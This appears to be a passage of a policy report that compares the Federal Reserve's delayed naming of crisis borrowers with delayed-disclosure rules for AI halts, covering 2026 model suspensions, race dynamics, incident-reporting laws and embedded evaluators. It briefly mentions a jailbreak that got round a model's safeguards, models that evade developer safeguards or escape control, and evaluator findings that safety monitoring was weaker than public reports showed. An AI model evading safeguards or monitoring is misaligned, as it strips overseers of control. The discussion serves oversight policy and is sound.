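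The format mattered because nobody could see what a bank owed in total without combining both releases. Bloomberg extracted the discount window loans from the PDFs and merged them with the spreadsheets and more data from July 2011. It published daily totals for each bank that August, almost five months after the Fed handed over the CD.

### Who had borrowed

The public already knew that the Fed was lending on a huge scale, but not how much of the money went to foreign banks. Dodd-Frank required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to analyse the loans. GAO's *Federal Reserve System* (2011) found that about 65 percent of the Term Auction Facility's lending went to the American branches and subsidiaries of foreign institutions. When GAO ranked borrowers by how much they had borrowed and for how long, seven of the top ten were European.

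Paul told the hearing that foreign banks had taken 88 percent of discount window loans at the peak. Thomas Baxter of the New York Fed replied that the law requires the Fed to treat foreign banks' branches like American banks, and that most such branches are in New York. New York Fed staff told GAO that many foreign banks had dollar assets that they could no longer finance elsewhere and could pledge to the Fed but not to their own central banks. The explanation is reasonable, but the Fed did not have to give it publicly until the borrowers' names were released.

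The records also showed how heavily the largest American firms had relied on the Fed. *Secret Fed Loans Helped Banks Net $13 Billion* (Ivry, Keoun and Kuntz, 2011), a Bloomberg report, put peak borrowing at $107 billion for Morgan Stanley in September 2008, $99.5 billion for Citigroup in January 2009 and $91.4 billion for Bank of America in February 2009. Manufacturers including General Electric and Harley-Davidson also borrowed, according to the Foreign Policy Association's *Fed Doled Free Corporate Cash During Crisis*.

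### Why the totals differ

Newspapers reported different totals from the first day. The Los Angeles Times' *Fed discloses details of its crisis lending* (2010) put the total at more than $2 trillion, while Newsday put it at more than $3.3 trillion.

GAO illustrates the problem with a securities dealer that borrows $10 billion overnight, repays it the next day and borrows it again, for 30 business days in a row. Adding up the loans gives $300 billion, although the dealer never owed more than $10 billion. A bank that takes a one-month loan of $10 billion adds only $10 billion to the total. The dealer then seems to have borrowed 30 times as much as the bank, though both had the same amount of the Fed's money for about the same time.

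The Primary Dealer Credit Facility lent overnight, so adding up its loans counts the same money again each time it was re-lent. According to the Levy Institute (2024), the facility made 1,376 loans that add up to almost $9 trillion, but the most that borrowers owed it at any one time was about $157 billion. Both figures are correct, but only the smaller one measures how much the Fed stood to lose if every borrower failed. The larger one gives some idea of how often the Fed had to decide to lend again.

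To compare loans of different lengths, GAO multiplied each loan by the number of days it ran and divided by 365. A $10 billion loan counts as $10 billion if it ran for a year, but as about $27 million if it ran overnight. The adjustment changed both the total and the ranking of borrowers. Morgan Stanley, which had borrowed mostly overnight, fell from second to sixteenth, while Bank of America rose from fourth to first.

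Bloomberg's first main total, $1.2 trillion, was what firms owed the Fed on December 5, 2008, when their debt peaked. Its second, $7.77 trillion, was everything the Fed had committed by March 2009, including guarantees and the unused parts of lending limits. For example, a facility that could lend up to $200 billion but had lent $70 billion would add $200 billion to the second total. Neither total was a sum of renewed loans.

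Fed chairman Ben Bernanke responded on December 6, 2011, in a letter to four senior lawmakers. He wrote that recent articles contained "egregious errors", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bernanke criticizes news reports on Fed’s emergency lending* (2011). In an attached memo, which the newswire MNI reproduced, Fed staff called the $7.7 trillion figure and still larger ones "wildly inaccurate" and said that credit under the liquidity programmes had never exceeded about $1.5 trillion.

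| Total | What it counts | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion | Loans that firms owed on December 5, 2008 | Ivry and colleagues |
| $1.5 trillion | All credit outstanding under the liquidity programmes at the peak, December 2008 | Fed memo, in MNI |
| $7.77 trillion | Loans, guarantees and lending limits by March 2009 | Ivry and colleagues |
| $16.1 trillion | Every loan from the broad programmes, counted again at each renewal | GAO |
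| $1.1 trillion | The same loans, each weighted by its length in years | GAO |

The two sides hardly disagreed about the peak, and Bloomberg's figure was the lower one. The memo's warning about double-counting applies to the $16.1 trillion but not to Bloomberg's totals. Its other warning, against treating potential lending as actual lending, applies to the $7.77 trillion if a reader takes that for money lent. Bloomberg said what the figure included, but it was easy to misread, and the ABA Journal, a lawyers' magazine, had to correct its summary of the report.

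### Did the banks profit from cheap loans?

Bloomberg also estimated that the loans had earned banks a total of $13 billion across 190 firms. It took each bank's net interest margin, the gap between what a bank earns on its assets and what it pays to borrow, and multiplied it by the bank's average debt to the Fed. A bank with a margin of 3 percent a year that owed the Fed $10 billion for three months would have gained $75 million.

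This method assumes that banks earned as much on the Fed's money as on their ordinary loans. A JPMorgan spokesman objected that banks had probably put the money into very short-term investments, which pay less. Part of a bank's margin also compensates it for the risk that loans go bad, so the whole margin is not a subsidy. A better measure of the subsidy is the difference between what the Fed charged and what the bank would have paid elsewhere.

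In one auction, on October 20, 2008, the Fed agreed to lend $113.3 billion for 28 days at 1.1 percent, when banks were charging each other 3.8 percent for one-month loans, according to Financial Advisor's *Wall Street Aristocracy Got $1.2 Trillion in Secret Loans*, a reprint of Bloomberg's August report. The difference comes to roughly $240 million in interest over the 28 days. Even that probably overstates what the banks saved, because the Fed's loans were secured and banks normally lent to each other without collateral.

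The Fed replied in the memo that it had priced most of its facilities at a penalty over "normal market rates" and that its rates "did not provide a subsidy to borrowers". But a rate above what banks pay in normal times can still be far below what they would pay in a panic, which is when they borrowed. The Fed also pointed out that its emergency lending had earned about $20 billion in interest for the Treasury. That shows the taxpayer did not lose money, but a lender can make a profit and still charge less than the market would. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, and its $13 billion figure is best read as a rough upper estimate of the banks' gain.

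### What came too late to change

The memo said that no lending programme had ever been secret. That was true, since the Fed announced each programme and published its totals, but it did not name the borrowers. From June 2009, the Fed's monthly reports to Congress gave the average borrowing of the five largest discount window borrowers as a group. If that group owed $100 billion, a reader could not tell whether each bank owed $20 billion or one owed $80 billion. Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee at the time, told Bloomberg that he knew about the emergency efforts but "didn't know the specifics".

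The first decision made without the borrowers' names was the bank rescue law of October 2008, which created the $700 billion Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP) to buy troubled assets. The Treasury switched to putting capital into banks only after the law passed. Morgan Stanley's borrowing peaked on the day Congress rejected the first version of the bill. Two former Treasury officials told Ivry and colleagues that even the aides who set up TARP had not seen the details of the Fed's lending, although the Treasury relied on the Fed's advice on which banks were healthy enough to receive the money.

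Publishing Morgan Stanley's name that day could easily have ruined the bank, and the news might have made Congress more willing to pass the bill. But the Fed could have told a few Treasury officials without telling the market, so keeping the information from them is much harder to justify.

The delay probably mattered more in 2010, when markets were calmer. In April, Senators Sherrod Brown and Ted Kaufman introduced a bill to shrink the six largest banks. Those banks had owed the Fed as much as $460 billion in total, but neither senator could cite the figure. The bill failed, and Dodd-Frank became law in July without such a limit. Brown said in 2011 that lawmakers in both parties "would change their votes now", and Kaufman thought he could have found more support. Both men already wanted smaller banks, so their opinion is weak evidence of how their opponents would have voted. Congress also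 knew that it lacked the borrowers' names, and it could have demanded them before the vote instead of ordering the Fed to publish them in December.

Even if Dodd-Frank's disclosure rules had applied during the crisis, Congress would have passed the Act without many of the borrowers' names. Discount window and auction loans from the weeks after Lehman's failure in September 2008 would have been due for release on September 30, 2010, two months after the Act passed. Most of the section 13(3) facilities closed on February 1, 2010, so their borrowers would have stayed unnamed until February 2011. Under these rules, a legislature that reforms the banking system within two years of a crisis will usually not know who borrowed.

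David Jones, a former New York Fed economist, thought the Fed could have published the data by mid-2009. That would have informed the debate, but the auctions were still running, and publication might have scared off banks that needed them. The Fed could instead have told the committees' leaders in confidence. The 2008 law already provided for such reports on section 13(3) lending, though not on the auctions or the discount window. Even a full confidential report would have been of limited use to Kaufman, because he would not have been allowed to cite it when seeking votes.

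Investors were in a worse position than lawmakers, who could at least pass another law. On November 26, 2008, Bank of America's chief executive told shareholders in a letter that he led "one of the strongest and most stable major banks in the world". The bank owed the Fed $86 billion that day. Anyone who bought shares because of the letter learned about the debt two years later, just as Lloyds shareholders learned about HBOS's loans a year after their vote. Shareholders might have judged the chief executive's statement differently had they known about the debt, though the debt does not prove the statement false, since a sound bank may borrow heavily in a panic.

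### What the late records still achieved

With the records, the public could check claims made while the borrowers' names were secret. In March 2010, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told shareholders that the bank had used the Term Auction Facility at the Fed's request, to encourage others. According to the records, its borrowing peaked at $48 billion in February 2009, more than a year after the auctions began. The Fed may well have made the request, but setting an example would hardly have required borrowing so much so late.

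Officials could also correct mistaken suspicions. At the June 2011 hearing, Representative Walter Jones said the United States was firing missiles at Libya and asked why the Fed had made 73 loans to Arab Banking Corporation, a bank partly owned by Libya's central bank. Scott Alvarez, the Fed's general counsel, answered that the bank was in Bahrain and that the Libyans had bought a substantial part of it only after it had repaid the loans.

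The most thorough check was GAO's audit, which looked for favouritism and found that the Fed had generally offered all eligible borrowers the same terms. Only 50 of the 1,376 loans from the Primary Dealer Credit Facility had too little collateral, and the shortfall was about 0.1 percent of the facility's total lending. But GAO also found that the Fed had let an entity sponsored by AIG keep using one programme after a rule change that would probably have excluded it, and staff could not readily produce documents to explain why. GAO made seven recommendations, which the Board agreed would help in future crises. The auditors did not need the public release, because Congress had given them access to the Fed's records.

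Publication put the Fed under pressure to explain itself, and Bernanke's letter came only eight days after Bloomberg's article. But publication did not shorten the delay for later loans. The Board's Inspector General (Federal Reserve OIG, 2013) recommended keeping the exemption from freedom of information requests because earlier release could do harm, and the Board agreed.

### The 2023 loans, published in 2025

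The bank runs of March 2023 were the first banking panic covered by the two-year rule. At the time, readers of the Fed's weekly totals could take the record jump in discount window lending as a sign that many banks were in trouble. The Fed published data on the individual loans in quarterly batches during 2025, and Huther and Gohel used them to trace most of the spring's borrowing to First Republic.

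Well-informed investors could have guessed this in 2023, because First Republic had announced its borrowing. But they could not see that on April 21 the bank had swapped its 90-day loan for a shorter one. Huther and Gohel think the likely reason was a new assessment of the bank's condition and collateral. If so, the Fed had become more worried three days before the bank published the results that alarmed its investors. The public could not ask about this until 2025, about two years after First Republic closed.

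The data also don't establish why each bank borrowed. Huther and Gohel tried to separate real need from test loans, using clues such as the loan's length and whether its amount looked "generic". They concede that this works badly in a panic, when supervisors may encourage healthy banks to borrow. By their count, more banks than before were still borrowing out of need in September 2023, though the total had fallen long before. Both worked for the bankers' trade association, which has an interest in showing that the trouble was limited to a few banks, but anyone can now repeat their analysis with the same data.

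### When is a late record useful?

A binding deadline made a large difference because disclosure no longer depended on whether the officials who had made the loans thought the time was right. The Fed resisted Bloomberg's requests for nearly three years, but it met Dodd-Frank's disclosure deadline about four months after the Act passed.

The data also have to be complete enough for outsiders to do their own calculations. GAO knew how long each loan lasted, so it could show that the $16.1 trillion figure was misleading. With only names and amounts, readers could not have told a dealer that renewed one loan 30 times from a dealer that borrowed 30 times as much. Spreadsheets are also better than thousands of pages of PDFs, because most people who might check the figures do not have a newsroom's staff.

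A firm publication date and good data cannot help with decisions made before publication. For those decisions, someone outside the central bank has to know the borrowers' names while they are still secret and have the power to act on that information. The Treasury officials who ran TARP had that power but did not know the names. In 2023, when the Fed lent First Republic tens of billions of dollars through the discount window, it still did not have to tell Congress which bank was borrowing.

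## Do the reasons for delay apply to AI halts?

The reasons for delay apply to some details of an AI halt, but hardly to the fact that it happened. Technical details can help attackers, and news of a system's abilities can spur rivals, so there is a case for withholding both for a time. Naming a company that has stopped a system is much less dangerous than naming a bank that has borrowed, and the system's users may need the name to protect themselves. Nobody seems to have proposed the central bank model for AI halts, so the comparison is an inference from separate debates about bank lending, dangerous information and technology races.

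### What an announcement gives away

An AI halt stops the training, release or use of an AI system because of a danger. A developer can halt its own system, or a government can order it to. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, had both kinds of halt in 2026.

At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a government order to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for every customer. Stan (2026) noted in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the models had launched three days earlier.

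An announcement of a halt can contain five facts: that a halt occurred, whose system it was, why it happened, the technical detail of the danger, and how capable the system is. In June the public learned on the same day that a halt had occurred and whose system it was. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so Anthropic published its own understanding of the reason, which was that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic added that it had seen the method find only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass.

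Readers can follow the dispute from this account without learning how the bypass works. The account also gives some evidence of how capable the system is, though Anthropic had reason to understate the danger because it was contesting the order as disproportionate.

A delay could therefore cover some of these facts and not others. The table's entries are judgements about what disclosing each fact would reveal, not research findings.

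| Fact | What immediate release could leak | How rivals might react | Does the public need it for protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A halt occurred | Little, beyond the existence of a danger | Check their own systems, or speed up | Yes, if the system was in use |
| Whose system | Which system to probe or steal | Court its customers, or use the time to catch up | Yes, if they use it |
| Why | The kind of danger, which narrows an attacker's search | Look for the same fault | Usually, in general terms |
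| Technical detail | The means of doing harm | Repair the same fault, or copy the method | Rarely, unless they can make the repair |
| How capable | That a feat is possible | Race to match it | Sometimes, to judge what attackers can now do |

### The danger of telling attackers

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines such hazards as risks from spreading "true information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs only a general idea, because a skilled reader can work out the rest. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a danger that others could already have known about but had not picked out from many possibilities.

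The technical detail behind a halt is a data hazard. The stated reason can be dangerous too, even without that detail, because attackers can use it to decide where to look. Suppose several companies' models share a weakness. One company discovers it and halts its model, and the others need eight weeks to repair theirs. An attacker has 50 possible weaknesses to test, at one a week, and only one is real. Without the announcement, the attacker has a 16 percent chance of finding it before the repairs are done. If the announcement narrows the list to five, the attacker is certain to find it within five weeks.

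Once the other companies have repaired their models, the announcement no longer helps the attacker. In this example, the argument supports a delay of eight weeks but not two years.

Two security findings from 2026 show that the case for delaying disclosure depends heavily on who is exposed when the news comes out. In both cases, people used AI models to find a flaw whose publication could have helped attackers, though neither case was an AI halt.

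HAWK is a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On July 28 Anthropic published an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

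Nobody had deployed HAWK, so attackers had nothing to exploit and a delay would have protected no one. Engineers might also have spent the delay building products around a weak scheme. But publication revealed that an AI model could do in 60 hours what experts had not managed in two years, which may encourage attempts to break schemes that people do use. That risk would have remained even if Anthropic had left out every detail of the attack.

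The programming language PHP was in the opposite position, because an estimated 70 percent of websites use it. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026), its developers shipped emergency fixes on October 21 for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models. Word of the flaws leaked early, while much of the web was exposed. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) recounts that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26 attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

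The case for secrecy is much stronger here, since attackers with AI might have moved faster than the people installing the fixes. But the news also helped defenders. The BBC could limit access because it knew of the danger, and it didn't need the technical detail. The lack of mass attacks in the first five days may mean the warnings worked, or that the flaws were harder to exploit at scale than people feared.

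A halted AI system resembles HAWK if nobody can run it. Attackers cannot misuse a model that is switched off unless they have stolen its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If other companies' models share the weakness, those models resemble PHP until someone repairs them. If Anthropic was right in June that other public models could find the same flaws, switching off two models removed little of the danger, and keeping the halt secret would have protected few people.

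The hazard argument therefore supports giving the details first to the people who can make repairs, but it is a much weaker reason to hide that a halt has happened.

### The danger of telling rivals

A halt also gives competitors a chance to catch up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability, drawn at random, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, where

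score = capability − safety

The winner's AI is then safe with a probability equal to the safety level the winner chose. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success.

Surprisingly, more information makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams gain nothing from each other's success (e = 1) and have capabilities from 0 to 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. The average risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if each also knows the other's.

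In that last case the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, because the team behind will drop its own precautions to catch up. A leader that is 0.8 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.3, the risk is 70 percent. A halt uses up some of the lead, and announcing it tells the other teams that they have a better chance of winning. By this reasoning, publicity makes it harder for the leader to be careful.

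The result does not always hold. If e is 0.5 and capabilities run from 0 to 1, the average risk is 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability, but 42 percent when both capabilities are public. A leader that knows it is well ahead can be careful without losing its lead, and in this version that benefit outweighs the harm of disclosure. The model also does not include halts. Each team chooses its safety level once, and no team can stop, see what the others do, or agree with them to slow down.

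Secrecy can make a race worse when rivals misjudge each other's progress. Suppose a company needs 14 weeks to test a new model properly but cuts its tests to eight because it expects a competitor to release one then. If the competitor has secretly halted for six weeks, the company could have finished its tests and still released its model on the same day. But if it had known about the halt, it could also have kept to eight weeks and used the gap to win customers. Publicity therefore helps if the company was cutting its tests only for fear of falling behind, but does harm if it wanted to get ahead.

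Anthropic's halt gives a little evidence about how rivals respond. On November 30 its chief executive, Amodei (2026), disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

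Amodei had a reason to make the delay public. He believes responsible practices spread from one company to another in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. Other companies cannot copy a practice they don't know about, so a secret halt could not have this effect.

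So far the response has been mostly statements. Amodei first called for slower progress in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Two days after the November announcement, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wanted to pace development. A company can want to slow down without halting a system, and a few days is too soon to tell whether anyone will match the delay. Mowshowitz also objects to the strategy of leading by example while racing towards more powerful AI, because it encourages others to copy the racing as well as the safety practices.

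The pause may have delayed dangerous capabilities too little to test either side's argument. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It puts the median setback from the pause in pretraining at only two to three days, because other research continues, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. If companies are three months apart, a six-week setback would be about half the gap, but a three-day setback would be about a thirtieth. If the estimate is right, rivals who heard the news had little to gain by speeding up, and matching the delay would have added little safety.

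Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China" before negotiating a joint slowdown. Amodei rejects a pause because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Either way, a halt can signal seriousness to China only if China learns of it.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of AI companies, describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. The employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for a deliberate, shared slowdown. Each participant would need to know that the others had really slowed, so such an agreement would need more disclosure between rivals, though not necessarily to the public. Amodei mentions that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting incidents,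 which could perhaps carry this information privately.

The race argument is strongest against publishing what a halted system can do. If a company announces that it halted a model because the model had learned to do the work of a whole research team, its rivals learn that this is possible and that they may be behind. They learn much less if the company says only that it halted a model for safety reasons.

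### Where a halt differs from a loan

Naming a bank can cause the failure that depositors fear, whereas naming the developer of a halted AI system may drive away customers but does not make the system more dangerous. Users who protect themselves, for example by patching their software or no longer relying on the model's answers, usually make other people safer too. The nearest equivalents to a bank run are attackers rushing to exploit an unpatched flaw and rivals rushing to catch up. Both depend more on the nature of the danger and the system's abilities than on the developer's name.

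A bank also has to ask for a loan, and publicity can deter it from asking, as it deterred many banks in 1932. An imposed halt doesn't depend on a company's request, so deterrence matters mainly when a company discovers a danger itself and could choose not to report it.

Suppose ten dangerous faults appear in a year. The government finds two through its own tests and hears about the other eight from developers. If developers report only half as many because they expect immediate publicity, the government learns of six faults, and the systems with the other four may keep running. A legal duty to report would weaken this argument for delay, but only if someone could catch a company that didn't report.

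Publicity might not deter every company. A loan suggests that a bank is weak, whereas a company can present a voluntary halt as a sign of care, as Anthropic did in November. This creates the opposite problem, because a company could gain a reputation for caution by announcing a halt that requires little sacrifice. Anthropic did more than delay, though. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that it was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' capabilities to safety work. Immediate publicity is most likely to silence companies that can't present their halts favorably, such as those that halt a system because an employee stole it or because it escaped their control.

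The two-year delay in disclosing bank loans relies on the information becoming less sensitive over time. Information about what an AI system can do may become less sensitive even sooner. Amodei estimates that American companies are at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models in most cases, so an ability that would surprise rivals today may be ordinary in a year.

A dangerous method may stay dangerous indefinitely. If a model worked out an easy way to make a lethal pathogen, the method could be just as useful to a terrorist in 2028 as in 2026. A software flaw becomes less useful to attackers as people install the fix. No single delay suits all of these cases. Two years would be far too long for a warning about a flaw in PHP and probably longer than necessary for news of a model's abilities, but it could be far too short for the pathogen method.

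A central bank can usually lend without the borrower's customers noticing, but the end of a public service can't be hidden from its users. Fable 5's customers knew they had lost access in June even without an explanation. A week later, Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Dragos and Cisco, could still use a preview version, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had lost its access. Outsiders could learn something about the order's reach by comparing who still had access.

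A company can stop a training run without customers noticing, so Anthropic could choose when to reveal its November delay. Hiding the fact that a halt happened is therefore practical mainly for systems not in public use. The public also has less need for a prompt warning about those systems, unless someone has stolen one or one has already done damage.

When people can see a halt but not the reason for it, they look for their own explanation. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reported that the US government lifted its controls after less than three weeks and that access began to return on July 1. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, wrote that the Commerce Department had never explained the controls, and that they came after the Pentagon flagged Anthropic as a supply chain risk. This sequence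 does not show that the two were connected, but without an official explanation, outsiders could not rule out that the government had acted for reasons other than safety.

A completely secret halt would be even easier to misuse. A company could show officials a misleading demonstration of a competitor's model and win the competitor's customers while the model was off the market. A developer could halt a system to cover up theft or sabotage by its own staff and cite safety as the reason for saying nothing. Worse misconduct would make the news more alarming, which would strengthen the developer's argument for secrecy. The Bank of England's approach to secret loans has the same flaw.

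Because of these risks, it matters who decides. Karpf doubts that the AI industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei wanted to set the pace of a race that Anthropic was winning. Amodei would let the government block the training or release of dangerous models, but through a defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland agrees that the government should have this power, because companies cannot be trusted to weigh the risks of their own products accurately. But he doubts that the government can avoid contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is in a poor state.

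If officials will sometimes be wrong, the company they stop needs a way to challenge them. In June, Anthropic could tell the public about the order, and why it disagreed, on the day the order arrived. It is unclear whether this helped end the halt. A bank that borrows in an emergency usually wants its name kept secret, but a company ordered to halt may want the order published more than anyone else does.

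## What could a delayed-disclosure rule for AI halts look like?

A rule for AI halts could borrow most of its parts from existing arrangements. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require AI developers to report serious incidents to officials within days, while the public learns less, and later. But none of these laws requires the developer of a general-purpose model to report a halt as such. Evaluators who work inside Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements that limit what they may publish. Security researchers usually give a software maker time to repair a flaw before they describe it in public.

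### What the incident-reporting laws require

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk |
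| Deadline | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Public-records requests | Reports are exempt | Exemption at least for trade secrets and competitively harmful material | Officials have a duty of confidentiality, and EU access law has exceptions |
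| Publication | Yearly summary, anonymised and aggregated | Yearly report by a new state office | No duty to publish incident reports |

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds of reportable incident: model tampering that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that comes to pass, a loss of control that leads to injury or major property damage, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. According to the statute's text on CounselStack, the report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The state may but need not share the report with the Legislature, the Governor and the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).

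California's exemption from public-records requests has no end date, so it is closer to the Fed's old practice of never naming borrowers than to Dodd-Frank's two-year delay.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. Its 72-hour reporting limit, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes as a marked departure from California's 15 days, will not always bring an earlier report. According to the governor's memo, which appears in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. If a developer notices strange behaviour on day 0 and takes 30 days to decide that it qualifies, the New York report is due by day 33. California's 15 days run from discovery, so if discovery means the first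 sign of trouble, the California report is due by day 15.

The EU's AI Act requires reports "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets specific deadlines. Companies that sign the code have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

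A halt would appear in any of these reports only as the developer's response to an incident. Neither of Anthropic's halts in 2026 seems to have involved an incident as California defines it. The June order followed the discovery of a jailbreak that had caused no known injury, and Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the November delay. Developers must also give California a confidential assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. A halt to an unreleased model might appear there if the developer chose to mention it.

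The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring providers to report a halt. If a provider withdraws or disables a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, because it breaks the rules, the provider must tell its distributors and the organisations that use the system. If the system is dangerous, the provider must also tell the authorities. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. The duty to report does not cover general-purpose models as such. The Commission can ask a provider to restrict or withdraw one of these models, but the Act sets no deadline for telling the public about such a request.

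Federal laws may yet replace the state ones. New York's new office can accept federal rules as an alternative standard for incident reports, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden much of state law.

### What evaluators inside the companies may publish

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, roughly the access its own risk staff have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories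 fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic decides what falls into these categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is the race argument for secrecy. METR still published its main conclusions about risk, with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly how much is missing but cannot check the conclusions.

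A public account can also mislead without being false. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares two versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a doubling. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be more than a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

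Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, found a similar gap on safety monitoring. These METR researchers worked from the private report under older terms, which let Anthropic veto or redact their review, though it did neither. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version, and these led the researchers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, since examples of what monitoring misses could help someone evade it. But readers of the public report got too favourable a picture and had no way to correct it.

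OpenAI's terms, announced on November 16, are tighter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive. Under the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had said in September that it wanted time to fix problems before evaluators published them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms agreed with one evaluator, Apollo Research, that bar OpenAI from requesting a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

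Another evaluator, Transluce, is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This restriction would matter in a halt because outsiders cannot see a company stop an internal model, and an evaluator who learned of it might be free to tell only that committee.

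Evaluators can at least describe the limits on their work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential to the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo has since said that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users.

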